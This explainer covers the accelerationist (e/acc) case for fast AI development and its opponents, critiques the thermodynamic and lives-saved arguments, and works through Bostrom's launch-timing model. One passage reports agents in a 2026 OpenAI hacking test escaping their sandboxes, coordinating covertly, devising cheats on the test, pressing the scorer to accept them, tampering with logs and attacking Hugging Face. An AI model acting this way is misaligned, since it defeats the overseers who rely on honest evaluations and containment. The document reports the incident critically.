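# Accelerationist arguments for rapid AI development and the public opposition to it

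## Who wants AI developed faster, who wants it stopped, and the terms they use

Accelerationism is a family of views that people should intensify technological and economic change instead of restraining it. Since about 2022 the word has come up mostly in arguments over artificial intelligence. The best-known accelerationists in those arguments belong to effective accelerationism, or e/acc (pronounced "ee-ack"), a movement that began on Twitter, favours unrestricted AI development and opposes regulation. A looser collection of researchers, campaigners and ordinary citizens opposes them and wants the companies building the most capable systems to slow down or stop. Some ask for a pause and others for a permanent ban, and many think neither will happen unless the public organises to demand it.

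The disagreement is partly about facts and partly about values. Andrew Critch, who runs the AI safety firm Encultured AI, spoke to Dodds for *Inside the political split between AI designers that could decide our future*. He thinks humanity faces an extinction threat from its handling of AI, and that many people in e/acc "either don't believe that, or think that it's okay". Evidence of danger might persuade e/acc supporters who don't believe in the threat, but not those who are content for machines to replace biological humans.

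### Five terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work humans can. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Neither term implies that the machine feels anything, though some writers use them as if they did. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, an essay critical of Silicon Valley's AI ideologies, describes AGI as a "truly sentient, hyperintelligent" being, which adds both consciousness and superintelligence to the definition.

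Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems and each generation speeds up the next, would lead from AGI to superintelligence. If it happened, that step might take far less time than reaching AGI, though no one knows how much less. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers or users intend, whether or not those intentions are good. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects, which includes cases where people survive but lose control of their future for good.

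In short, opponents worry that companies will build AGI, that the AGI will speed up research into its own successors, and that superintelligence will arrive before anyone has learned to align it, with no second chance to get it right. Accelerationists either dispute a step in this sequence or welcome the outcome.

### From French philosophy to e/acc

The idea is older than the present AI industry, and it came from the left. In *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), the French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari asked whether a revolutionary should withdraw from the world market or go further into it. They leaned towards going further, and borrowed a phrase from Nietzsche, to "accelerate the process". They believed that capitalism dissolves old customs and fixed roles more thoroughly than any earlier system, and that this might work against capitalism too if it were pushed far enough.

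Nick Land, an English philosopher born in 1962, kept the idea of acceleration but gave up the hope of getting past capitalism. He taught at the University of Warwick from 1987 to 1998, where he and Sadie Plant founded the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, a group of staff and students who mixed French theory with cyberpunk novels, jungle music and eventually the occult. Land treats capitalism as an autonomous force that remakes society as it intensifies, and in his writing of the 1990s this process ends with machine intelligence surpassing and eliminating humanity. He had a breakdown in the early 2000s, later moved to Shanghai, and became a founding author of the Dark Enlightenment, a right-wing movement that rejects democracy and equality. In keeping with his earlier work, he objects to democratic politics partly because he thinks it delays the singularity, the point at which technological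 change escapes human control.

Benjamin Noys popularised the word "accelerationism" in a 2010 book as a name for a tendency he was attacking, and the tendency soon gained new adherents. Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams developed a left accelerationism, which holds that capitalism has stagnated and that the left should take over its technology, especially automation, to move beyond it. E/acc shares their enthusiasm for technology but almost nothing else, since it regards the market as the part of the system that works best. Far-right extremists use the word in an unrelated sense, to mean racial violence intended to bring about the collapse of society.

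E/acc dates from May 2022. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* traces it to a tweet that month by a pseudonymous user, Beff Jezos, who called it a product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere". Several of his peers replied asking what e/acc was. A newsletter by Jezos and three other pseudonymous authors appeared the same month and is the movement's earliest known text. In July, Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) followed it with *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which is more a numbered list of thoughts than an essay. They describe capitalism as a form of intelligence, a view they credit to Land in a footnote, and argue that open competition adapts better than control from the top. They appeal to thermodynamics to justify these views. Their aim is to hasten what they call the "technocapital singularity".

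Jezos and bayeslord draw explicitly on Land, but their mood is different. They promise a growing civilisation that spreads to the stars, and they invite readers to help build it. They also oppose part of effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the best ways of helping others. Many of its members had come to rank AI among the gravest risks, and Jezos and bayeslord complain in their notes of "anti-AGI factions of EA". The name "effective accelerationism" is a pun on "effective altruism".

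"Movement" may be slightly too strong a word for e/acc. Malcolm Collins, a pronatalist campaigner looking for allies, told Dodds that he could find no conferences, meetings or foundations, and that e/acc was mostly memes, blog posts and people who had added the tag to their profiles. Those people did not agree on much. Nick Davidov, a venture capitalist, uses e/acc to mean that progress generates the resources to repair the damage it causes. Rohan Pandey, an AI engineer, takes it to mean that people who build AI have a cosmic role that follows from physics. Descriptions of e/acc beliefs are therefore of little use unless they identify who holds them.

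In December 2023 *Forbes* identified the person behind the pseudonym Beff Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist and former quantum computing engineer at Google who had founded Extropic, an AI hardware start-up. A voice comparison by a forensics centre at the University of Colorado Denver supported the match. *Jeff Bezos and Elon Musk are shaping our future in outer space* (Mollman, 2023) reported at the end of that month that Verdon had begun to speak under his own name after the article. Because he sells AI hardware, he gains if AI development runs fast. That does not make his arguments wrong, but readers who had known only the pseudonym could now take his interest into account.

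Marc Andreessen brought money and a much larger audience to effective accelerationism (e/acc). He co-created Mosaic, one of the first web browsers, and co-founded Netscape and, with Ben Horowitz, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. He put "e/acc" in his online profile, as did Garry Tan, the head of the start-up accelerator Y Combinator. In October 2023 Andreessen published the roughly 5,000-word *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*, Horowitz and Andreessen (2023) presented it as a challenge to a pessimistic story about technology. In *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, Meyer (2023) described it as a political tract for libertarian capitalism that closes with a list of enemies, including risk management and tech ethics.

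Andreessen also acknowledges Land. Citation Needed points out that he credits Land with the term "techno-capital machine" and includes him in a list of "Patron Saints of Techno-Optimism". The connection between Warwick and Silicon Valley is therefore real, but it should not be overstated. Andreessen adopted Land's picture of markets and technology feeding each other without limit. He wants that process to continue because he expects it to make goods nearly free and raise people's quality of life, whereas human comfort was never the point of Land's version.

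### The people who want it slowed or stopped

Researchers had warned about uncontrolled AI for many years before a public campaign to halt it began around March 2023. OpenAI had just released its model GPT-4, and the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. The institute wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed the letter, as did Elon Musk. The leading laboratories carried on, and Musk launched his own AI company the same year.

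Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the earliest writers on the danger of AI, thought a six-month pause was far too short. Dodds reports that Yudkowsky called for a worldwide ban on advanced AI development, enforced by military action, and considered even nuclear war less dangerous than uncontrolled superintelligence.

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in 2023 to build a lasting movement around the letter's demand. The group wants an international agreement to halt the training of the most capable systems until developers can make them safe and the public has democratic control over them. Its volunteers write to legislators and hold lawful protests. Newer groups have called for outright bans. Stop AI, which activists formed in San Francisco in 2024, demands a permanent ban on AGI, and its members have blocked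 the doors of OpenAI's offices. ControlAI, based in London, lobbies lawmakers to prohibit superintelligence.

Some critics of the AI industry side with neither camp. Émile P. Torres, a philosopher who left the rationalist subculture around Yudkowsky, called the fight between EA and e/acc "a family dispute" in an interview with Dodds. Torres objects that both sides are absorbed in far-off futures while AI systems discriminate and damage the environment now. Citation Needed likewise warns against treating the debate as a match between two teams. The warning is fair and applies to any count of opponents, since a translator who has lost work to a chatbot and a researcher who fears extinction may sign the same petition for reasons that barely overlap. But people worried about extinction need not ignore present harms. Critch and Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, told Dodds that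 dealing equitably with the short-term problems is groundwork for dealing with the catastrophic ones.

### "Doomer" and "decel"

Accelerationists call their opponents "doomers" or "decels". A doomer is someone who expects a catastrophe from AI or takes the possibility seriously. The related slang term "p(doom)" means a person's estimate of the probability that AI will destroy humanity. A decel, short for decelerationist, is anyone accelerationists accuse of holding back progress, including people who oppose economic growth in general.

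"Doomer" and "decel" are both insults, and both are inaccurate. "Doomer" confuses a forecast with a policy, but someone may think catastrophe fairly likely and still oppose a pause as unworkable, or think it unlikely and want a pause anyway because the stakes are so high. "Decel" doesn't distinguish people who want cheaper energy and faster medicine but no superintelligence from people who want less of everything. "Opponents of rapid AI development" is longer but accurate. Both sides use insults. One businessman has called e/acc a cult, and Verdon has called EA a "death cult".

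The labels made events harder to understand in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and then had to take him back. Several board members had ties to EA. Within hours one e/acc supporter called the dismissal a "doomer terrorist opening salvo", and Verdon said nobody would trust doomers again. A person familiar with the board's thinking told Dodds that fear of extinction played little part, and that the directors mainly worried that Altman was gathering power and escaping their oversight. One anonymous source does not settle the matter, but employees had accused Altman of dishonesty, which fits this account better than it fits a conflict between philosophies.

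### Why the dispute sharpened in 2026

In those first years both camps were arguing largely about machines that did not exist. ChatGPT made things up, and many experts doubted that AI of its kind could ever develop into AGI. Models then advanced quickly. By the summer of 2026 developers were testing agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on computers by themselves) that could find and exploit security holes over several days. In July some of them broke out of a test in which OpenAI was evaluating the hacking skills of several models. The models had reduced safeguards, but other controls should have kept them off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the models communicated through unauthorised channels, exploited weaknesses in shared infrastructure, reached the internet and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts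 AI models and data for other developers. An unreleased research model was mainly responsible for the incident.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the agents' conduct for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. They worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days and state that, apart from redactions they note, OpenAI withheld nothing important to their conclusions. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, puts the number of agents at about 1,200 over the week of 7 to 13 July. Each ran in its own sandbox, which should have isolated it from the others, yet they coordinated on an unsanctioned message board. Within four hours they had a universal method of cheating on the test. They then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept the cheats, and tried to tamper with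 logs along the way. One of the investigators called the affair "a major warning shot" in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. These agents were taking a hacking test with their safeguards turned down, which limits what one can infer about ordinary products. But the assignment did not include attacking an outside company, and OpenAI describes the models' actions as misaligned with their tasks.

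### Positions on speed

The two camps overlap more than their slogans suggest. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, considers himself a techno-optimist but wants to speed up some technologies ahead of others, a view he calls defensive acceleration, or d/acc. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, a company at the frontier (the leading edge of AI capability), argued in September 2026 for pacing the frontier. A pause and a permanent ban can look identical at first, but supporters of a pause name conditions under which development would start again.

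| Position | What its holders want | A named holder |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | Unrestricted AI development, without AI regulation | Guillaume Verdon |
| Selective acceleration (d/acc) | Faster progress on technologies that protect people and spread power, ahead of dangerous ones | Vitalik Buterin |
| Pacing | Deliberate limits on how fast frontier AI improves, without a halt | Dario Amodei |
| Pause | A halt to the training of more capable frontier systems until developers meet stated conditions | PauseAI |
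| Permanent ban | No AGI, ever | Stop AI |

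## The argument that physics favours acceleration

Effective accelerationism's founding argument comes from thermodynamics, the physics of heat and work, and relies on the concepts of free energy and entropy. Free energy is energy that can still do useful work, such as the energy in sunlight or petrol. Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements of matter fit what an observer sees, and people often loosely call it disorder. Whenever something uses up free energy, total entropy rises.

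In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Beff Jezos and bayeslord argue that matter tends to arrange itself so as to use up free energy, and that this tendency produced life and markets and now favours AI. The ordered version below is partly a reconstruction, but it stays close to their text:

1. When energy flows through matter, the matter tends to reorganise so that it captures more free energy and turns it into entropy. Jezos and bayeslord call this "dissipative adaptation" and credit it to the physicist Jeremy England.
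2. Life is an example. Organisms replicate because more of them use up free energy faster, and evolution is a special case of the same tendency.
3. Intelligence is a quicker form of this adaptation, because it lets organisms spot patterns that help them get resources. Companies and states compete for resources too, so capitalism is also a form of intelligence.
4. AI can take the process further than biology can, since most free energy lies beyond the Earth and intelligence will need non-biological bodies to reach it.
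5. People should help the process along and not resist it.
6. Therefore people should develop AI as fast as possible and let free markets, not regulators, find the uses for it.

After its claim about AI, the argument moves from describing how the world works to saying that people ought to help the process along. The physics is shaky, but even an opponent who accepts all of it can reject that conclusion.

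### What England showed

England (2013), then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worked out how much heat something must give off to copy itself in *Statistical physics of self-replication*. He began from the fact that replication runs one way. One bacterium often becomes two, but nobody has seen one of the two turn back into the sugar and oxygen that went into it, although the laws governing individual atoms allow it.

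Physicists already knew how to connect this one-way character with heat. For a system in contact with surroundings at a fixed temperature, the more likely a microscopic change is compared with its reverse, the more entropy it adds to the surroundings. England extended this to large-scale changes such as cell division, where a vast number of atomic arrangements count as "one bacterium" or "two bacteria".

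He then applied the result to a simple replicator. Suppose each individual copies itself at a rate g, and each new copy falls back into its original ingredients at a rate δ. England's bound is:

q/T + s ≥ ln(g/δ)

Here q is the average heat released in making one copy, T is the temperature in units of energy, s is the change in the system's own entropy, and ln is the natural logarithm. The left-hand side is the total entropy produced per copy. If copying happens a thousand times as often as reversion, each copy must produce at least ln(1,000), or about 6.9, units of entropy. A population can grow only if g is larger than δ, so growth always produces entropy.

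Rearranging the formula gives the fastest net growth that a given amount of heat allows:

maximum of (g − δ) = δ × (e^(q/T + s) − 1)

England's paper comes closest to the e/acc claim with the result that, of two otherwise identical replicators, the one that gives off more heat has the potential to grow faster. But in the same equation, a replicator can also grow faster by being less durable, which raises δ. England points out that being simpler and quicker to fall apart can be an advantage.

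England's own example is RNA, a chemical relative of DNA. For an RNA molecule that doubles in an hour and has a half-life of four years, he calculates that copying must release at least about 7 kilocalories of heat per mole, and the reaction releases about 10. DNA lasts about 30 million years under comparable conditions, which raises the minimum to 16, so the same reaction releases too little heat for DNA to copy itself that fast. RNA's fragility may therefore have helped it to come first, as other scientists had already suggested on different grounds. England's claim for the approach is much more modest than a law of cosmic progress. MIT News' *How quickly can a bacterium grow* quotes him calling it a helpful way to get "a little bit more of a handle" on early selection pressures.

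England also estimated that the gut bacterium *E. coli* gives off less than six times the minimum heat that thermodynamics requires for its growth rate and durability, which he thought remarkably efficient. He added that thermodynamics might allow the bacterium to grow dramatically faster while giving off the same heat, and that the speed of its internal chemistry probably limits its growth much more than thermodynamics does.

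The bound sets the minimum entropy that a system must produce to copy itself. It does not imply that matter will tend to produce more entropy than this, or that producing entropy leads to self-copying. An electric heater, for example, produces entropy continuously without copying itself.

Even as a minimum, the bound may not constrain living things much. Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, accepts England's general framework but objects to this use of it. The objection concerns δ, which refers to a copy turning back into exactly the ingredients it came from. Kolchinsky shows that a replicator cannot both multiply and revert in this way at fixed rates per individual. If it could, the minimum entropy produced per copy would rise without limit as the population grew, but the actual amount is finite.

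Organisms die and leave waste products, which is a different process from replication in reverse. Kolchinsky puts the observed death rate of *E. coli* into England's formula and gets a minimum of 7.6 units of entropy per division. England estimates that the bacterium actually produces about 3.3 × 10^11 units, over 40 billion times as much. The inequality holds, but a cell uses more than 7.6 units' worth of free energy when it splits a single molecule of ATP, its basic fuel.

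### Whether the physics predicts intelligence

Jezos and bayeslord rely less on the replication bound than on a later paper by England and colleagues, *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, which is about matter driven by an outside source of energy. A critic of e/acc worked through the paper in *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an essay on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI. The critic found no mistake in the derivation, but little follows from it.

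England's later equation compares how likely a system is to end up in each of two states. The result depends on how near each state is to thermal equilibrium, how easily the path to it can reverse, how much energy the system dissipates on the way, and how much that dissipation varies from path to path. The e/acc version keeps only the amount of dissipation. If the other three factors are equal, the state reached with more dissipation is more likely, but they rarely are, and nobody can calculate them for anything as complicated as a planet.

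The essay illustrates this with a tree and with the planet Mercury. A tree in sunlight captures light, uses some of it to live, and eventually gives it all off as heat. Bare soil would also absorb the light and give it off as heat, so the tree hardly changes the total. The same goes for whole planets. Mercury is much smaller than the Earth but much closer to the Sun, so it receives and dissipates roughly as much solar energy, and it has no life. Whether life appears depends on chemistry, temperature and history, which scientists would have to study anyway.

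The claim that "the universe" favours acceleration also goes beyond England's theory, which covers systems that exchange heat with their surroundings and receive usable energy from outside. A dish of bacteria on a shaker and the Earth are both such systems, but the universe as a whole has no known outside source of energy. An accelerationist could limit the claim to the Earth, but would then need to explain why Mercury, which also receives energy from the Sun, has no known life.

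England's equations have no term for intelligence. Most descendants of the first microbes are still microbes, and they replicate very well. Jezos and bayeslord say that unconscious "zombie" intelligences are no cause for worry because conscious ones will outcompete them, but they offer no supporting calculation or experiment. The LessWrong critic notes that the best possible replicator might equally be a mindless machine. Even a sympathiser, writing in Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*, expects that understanding how life and consciousness emerge will require new physics, perhaps very different from today's.

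### Measuring progress by power

If thermodynamics doesn't single out intelligence, accelerationists might still measure progress by how much energy a civilisation uses. Many use the Kardashev scale, which the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964 to classify civilisations that astronomers might detect. A Type I civilisation uses energy on the scale of a planet, Type II on the scale of a star, and Type III on the scale of a galaxy.

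The American astronomer Carl Sagan later turned the types into a continuous scale:

K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10

P is the power a civilisation uses, in watts. Humanity uses about 2 × 10^13 watts. The base-10 logarithm of that number is 13.3, subtracting 6 leaves 7.3, and dividing by 10 gives K ≈ 0.73.

The scale is logarithmic, and each increase of 0.1 in K represents ten times the power. A score of 0.73 therefore does not mean that humanity is nearly three-quarters of the way to Type I.

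| K | Power in watts | Multiple of present use |
|---|---|---|
| 0.73 | 2 × 10^13 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 10^14 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 10^15 | 50 |
| 1.0 (Type I) | 10^16 | 500 |
| 2.0 (Type II) | 10^26 | 5 trillion |

Type I therefore requires 500 times the power humanity uses now. Reaching it would take a little over 300 years if power use grew by 2 per cent a year, and about 160 years at 4 per cent. This is one reason accelerationists care so much about AI. They hope that machines that do research and build things will allow growth that doesn't depend on the number of human workers. Without something like this, the upper levels of the scale are very far off.

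Sagan's formula does not account for how power is used, so power used to run hospitals counts the same as power used to attack them. If every household switched to lamps that gave the same light using a fifth of the electricity, K would fall slightly, although nobody would be worse off. Greater wealth has usually gone with greater energy use, so the scale is a reasonable rough indicator of what a civilisation can do, but that does not make it a good goal.

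If using up free energy were good in itself, a forest fire would be better than a forest. A fire spreads wherever it finds fuel and turns energy that the forest took decades to store into heat, much faster than the living forest would have. It creates nothing of value. Black holes are a more extreme case. The LessWrong critic calculates that throwing a bacterial colony's food supply into a black hole left by a dead star would produce more entropy than letting the bacteria eat it and multiply, however long they kept going.

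Accelerationists answer the wildfire objection by saying that a fire burns out, while a civilisation preserves itself, learns and looks for new sources of energy, and that this is what they want more of. That is a fair description of their aim, but it means they never valued dissipation for its own sake. Near the start of their notes, Jezos and bayeslord say that matter turns free energy into entropy, but near the end they say that civilisations turn free energy into "utility", and they don't remark on the switch. Physicists can measure entropy, but Jezos and bayeslord never define utility, so they leave open the question of what makes a future good.

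### From what nature does to what people should do

Even if the physics were right and nature did favour ever more intelligent systems, it would not follow that anyone ought to help. David Hume noticed in the eighteenth century that writers on morals often move from claims about what is to claims about what ought to be without explaining the step. Philosophers call this the is-ought gap. To cross it, the e/acc argument needs an extra premise, roughly that people should promote whatever nature tends towards.

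Few people would accept that premise if they saw its other implications. For most of history, a large share of children died of natural causes in infancy, and hardly anyone thinks this counts against vaccines. A reader commenting on *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* made the same point with a story about a doctor who won't treat a woman's cancer because, he says, it is the will of the universe that her body return its nutrients to the soil.

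Verdon, also known as Beff Jezos, debated Connor Leahy, an AI researcher who opposes the race to AGI. *My thoughts on the Beff Jezos Connor Leahy debate* paraphrases an exchange in which Verdon asked why Leahy liked friendship and answered that evolution had built the liking into humans. Leahy accused him of mixing "is" and "ought". The account sides with Verdon, and it is right on this narrow point, because he was making a factual claim about the cause of a preference. He would make the mistake Leahy described only if he went on to say that people should endorse whatever evolution favours, which would include the taste for revenge that it also built into humans.

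The better e/acc reply is that anyone who wants consciousness or civilisation to last has a practical reason to acquire energy and spread beyond one planet, because a civilisation that stays put will eventually suffer a catastrophe or lose its sun. This doesn't derive an "ought" from an "is", since it starts with a value and uses facts to work out how to serve it. But it only supports expanding eventually, and doesn't show how fast to go. Someone who wants civilisation to last for billions of years could reasonably take a few extra decades to make sure that AI does not end it.

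A comment on *What's the deal with effective accelerationism (e/acc)*, another LessWrong discussion, offers a psychological explanation of how people lose track of the difference. They like flourishing societies, notice that such societies use a lot of energy, and adopt energy use as a convenient measure of flourishing. Eventually they forget that it was only a measure, and favour energy use even when it conflicts with flourishing. This cannot show that any particular accelerationist reasons that way, but it would explain why correcting the physics changes so few minds.

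### Whether an inevitable process needs supporters

If the laws of physics guarantee acceleration, there seems to be little reason to campaign for it. As the LessWrong critic remarks, a person falling from an aeroplane doesn't get to decide whether to obey gravity. But if people can choose to slow AI down, the physical tendency towards acceleration isn't strong enough to settle whether they should.

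Accelerationists can say that the tendency is statistical. It makes some futures more likely, but human decisions still affect when or whether they arrive. This explains why a movement could matter, but accelerationists can then no longer suggest that resistance is pointless, since their opponents' decisions matter too. Giving AI builders a cosmic role, as Rohan Pandey does, doesn't help the argument either, because protesters outside OpenAI's offices are as much a product of thermodynamics as the engineers inside.

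Jezos and bayeslord also argue that more intelligent groups gain an advantage over their competitors and so become more common. This may well be true of companies and countries, and it could be a serious obstacle to any pause. But it is a forecast about rivalry, so the evidence for it has to come from economics and politics. Winning a competition also doesn't show that the winner acted rightly.

### The physics as a metaphor

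The thermodynamics can be read more charitably, as mainly a way of picturing markets that adapt. Verdon gives this reading some support in AlphaGrowth's *e/acc explained by @BasedBeffJezos*, where he recalls writing the principles at about the time he was founding his company. Thermodynamics was on his mind because he used it in engineering, and he wanted to connect those thoughts. Jezos and bayeslord also put "will of the universe" in quotation marks, which suggests that they don't believe the universe has intentions. One commenter on *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* thinks the real disagreement is about whether markets steer technology towards good outcomes, which has little to do with entropy.

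On this reading, the important theorem is the geneticist Ronald Fisher's, which says that natural selection raises a population's average fitness at a rate that depends on how much fitness varies within it. Suppose half a population is a strain growing at a rate of 1 per day and the other half is a strain growing at 3. The average is 2, and it rises as the faster strain takes over. If both strains grew at 2, selection would not change the average. Jezos and bayeslord conclude that a society needs many competing experiments, and that regulators reduce the variety. They add that regulators work from crude models of a chaotic system, with information that gets worse as it travels up a hierarchy, and that a corrupt or mistaken authority at the top can damage everything below it.

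Much of this is sensible, and economists have long made similar points about central planning without mentioning free energy. But it doesn't justify developing AI at full speed. Fitness in Fisher's theorem means success at reproducing in present conditions, so an addictive product may be very fit and still be bad for its users. And if society is too chaotic for regulators to predict, accelerationists can't predict that unrestricted AI will turn out well either.

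Selection also requires that the rest of the population survive the failures. Thousands of start-ups can go bankrupt while other firms learn from their mistakes. If an AI system caused human extinction, nobody would be left to learn from the mistake, so an accelerationist who relies on Fisher has to show that the failures will be small enough to survive.

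## The argument that delay costs lives

About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from disease or old age. Accelerationists say that advanced AI would cure much of what kills them and make the world rich enough to end poverty. If they are right, each year of delay means the deaths of people AI could have saved. This argument is humanitarian and doesn't depend on thermodynamics or a theory of markets, as some other accelerationist arguments do. It also allows a rough calculation of how much delay would be worthwhile.

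### Andreessen's claim and a more careful one

Marc Andreessen writes in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and he calls the deaths that AI would have prevented "a form of murder" (Fortune, 2023). He believes AI can save lives "if we let it", and that medicine is in the "stone age" compared with what humans and machines could do together (Axios, *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause*, 2023).

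Murder is the wrong word for delaying AI, because a murderer intends a death, whereas people who want AI slowed mostly hope to prevent deaths. By the same reasoning, rushing a technology that kills people would also be murder. Fortune similarly asks about the lives AI might end. Citation Needed suspects that people who profit from AI talk about curing every disease to distract from the harm it does now. That may be true, but it doesn't affect whether delay would lead to deaths.

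Defenders of a more careful version of the argument accept that some delays are worthwhile. They would support a one-year delay that cut the chance of human extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one percentage point. They favour acceleration because they think extinction is unlikely and doubt that waiting would make it less likely.

### How much safety a year of delay must buy

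At 170,000 a day, about 62 million people die each year, or roughly 0.75 per cent of the world's population. Let q be the share of those deaths that advanced AI would prevent. A year's delay then costs the lives of 0.75q per cent of people. If the delay also makes it less likely that AI kills everyone, each percentage point of reduction saves 1 per cent of people on average. So a delay of D years saves more lives than it costs only if:

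cut in extinction risk > 0.75 × q × D percentage points

| Length of delay | If AI prevents 10% of deaths | If AI prevents 50% | If AI prevents all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.08 points | 0.4 points | 0.75 points |
| 5 years | 0.4 points | 1.9 points | 3.8 points |
| 10 years | 0.75 points | 3.8 points | 7.5 points |

The careful accelerationists are right about their first example, because a one-year delay that lowers the risk by ten percentage points is worthwhile whatever share of deaths AI would prevent. They are right about the second only if AI would prevent more than about 13 per cent of deaths. At the present death rate, a ten-year delay would lead to about 620 million avoidable deaths even if AI could prevent every death, fewer than the nearly one billion that accelerationists sometimes claim.

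Whether a delay is justified also depends on the original risk of extinction. Suppose AI would prevent all deaths. If the risk is 1 per cent, a year's delay is justified only if it removes about three-quarters of that risk. If the risk is 20 per cent, removing about 3 per cent of it is enough. If the risk is below 0.75 per cent, no improvement in safety can justify a year's delay. People who disagree about delay may therefore agree on the ethics and differ only about how dangerous AI is.

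When the risk is high, the formula also overstates the loss of life from waiting, because some of the people who die during the delay would have died in the catastrophe anyway. With a 50 per cent risk, the threshold for a one-year delay falls from 0.75 points to about 0.4.

An average also hides how much people's interests differ. A year's delay benefits a person if it cuts extinction risk by more than their own chance of dying in that year. For a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, that chance is about 0.07 per cent, so a cut of 0.1 percentage points is enough. A patient with a one-in-three chance of dying this year would need a cut of 33 points.

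### Counting years of life

It may be better to count years of life lost than deaths, because anyone AI saves will still die later. Suppose AI cures many diseases but doesn't affect ageing, and each person it saves lives ten more years. The average person would lose about 40 years to extinction. A death during the delay then counts for a quarter as much as a death from extinction, and the threshold for a year's delay drops from 0.75q points to about 0.19q.

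If AI also stops ageing, the threshold rises back to about 0.75q. A person who dies just before the cure loses centuries of life, about as much as each person would lose if AI caused extinction. The humanitarian argument for speed is therefore much stronger if AI would end ageing than if it would only improve medicine.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose earlier work did much to make AI a serious topic in the study of existential risk, has developed this kind of calculation furthest. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. He starts with a choice between launching it now and never launching it. People now have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. Launching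 raises life expectancy if:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

Here x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, and the condition holds for any x below about 97 per cent. If people would gain only 20 years, raising their remaining life expectancy to 60 years, the limit falls to 33 per cent.

The 97 per cent figure comes from comparing launching now with never launching. That is the right comparison for a permanent ban, but the case for a pause depends on how much safer a later launch would be.

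### When to launch

Bostrom turns to that question next. His model has a starting risk of catastrophe, p₀, which safety work reduces by a fixed proportion each year. At 10 per cent a year, for example, a risk of 20 per cent falls to 18 and then to 16.2. Meanwhile people die at a constant yearly rate m₀, which a successful launch would lower to m₁. The launch date that gives people the most expected years of life is:

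t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here r is the continuous rate at which the risk falls. If the formula gives zero or less, the best policy is to launch at once. These are some of the waits that *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives:

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once |
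| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch at once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

In Bostrom's model, the best wait is longest when safety improves at a moderate pace. If progress is very slow, waiting achieves little, and if it is very fast, the danger soon passes. Bostrom considers this pattern robust. It holds when safety improves quickly, but the results are much less stable when it improves slowly. With a starting risk of 50 per cent and progress of 1 per cent a year, the best choice is to launch at once. If people value each future year 3 per cent less than the one before, waiting 29 years is best. If life after the launch would also be twice as good, launching at once is best again.

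The death rate Bostrom assumes matters even more. He sets m₀ at 2.5 per cent a year, because a constant annual risk of one in 40 gives an average of 40 years left to live. But only about 0.75 per cent of people now alive die each year, since most of them are young or middle-aged. His model therefore overstates deaths in the first years of waiting more than threefold. With a starting risk of 20 per cent and safety progress of 10 per cent a year, replacing 2.5 with 0.75 in his formula lengthens the best wait from eight months to about eleven years. The true figure would be a little lower, because the death rate of today's population would rise as it aged. If safety improves by only 1 per cent a year, launching at once is best in the model with either death rate.

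He then drops the assumption that safety improves steadily. Researchers can learn more from a finished system than from its predecessors, so he supposes a burst of safety progress once AGI exists. In one scenario AGI is five years away, and the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 5 per cent a year until then. After AGI arrives, the risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for about four months, then 25 per cent for a year, then more slowly. The best plan in this scenario is to wait 1.3 years after AGI arrives before deploying it. He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth": if developers could also choose when AGI arrives, they should build it immediately and then take the same pause.

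The idea of a safety windfall is plausible, but Bostrom assumes the rates rather than measuring them. The advice also depends on developers being able to contain a finished AGI while they study it. The attack on Hugging Face came from agents that were still being tested, and if a system can do serious harm before it leaves the laboratory, some of the danger comes before the pause.

The best launch date in the model can also carry a large risk. In a version that allows for people's dislike of gambling with their lives, if the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the best time to launch is after 8.4 years, when the chance of killing everyone is still about one in five. Bostrom says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

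### Whose gamble it is

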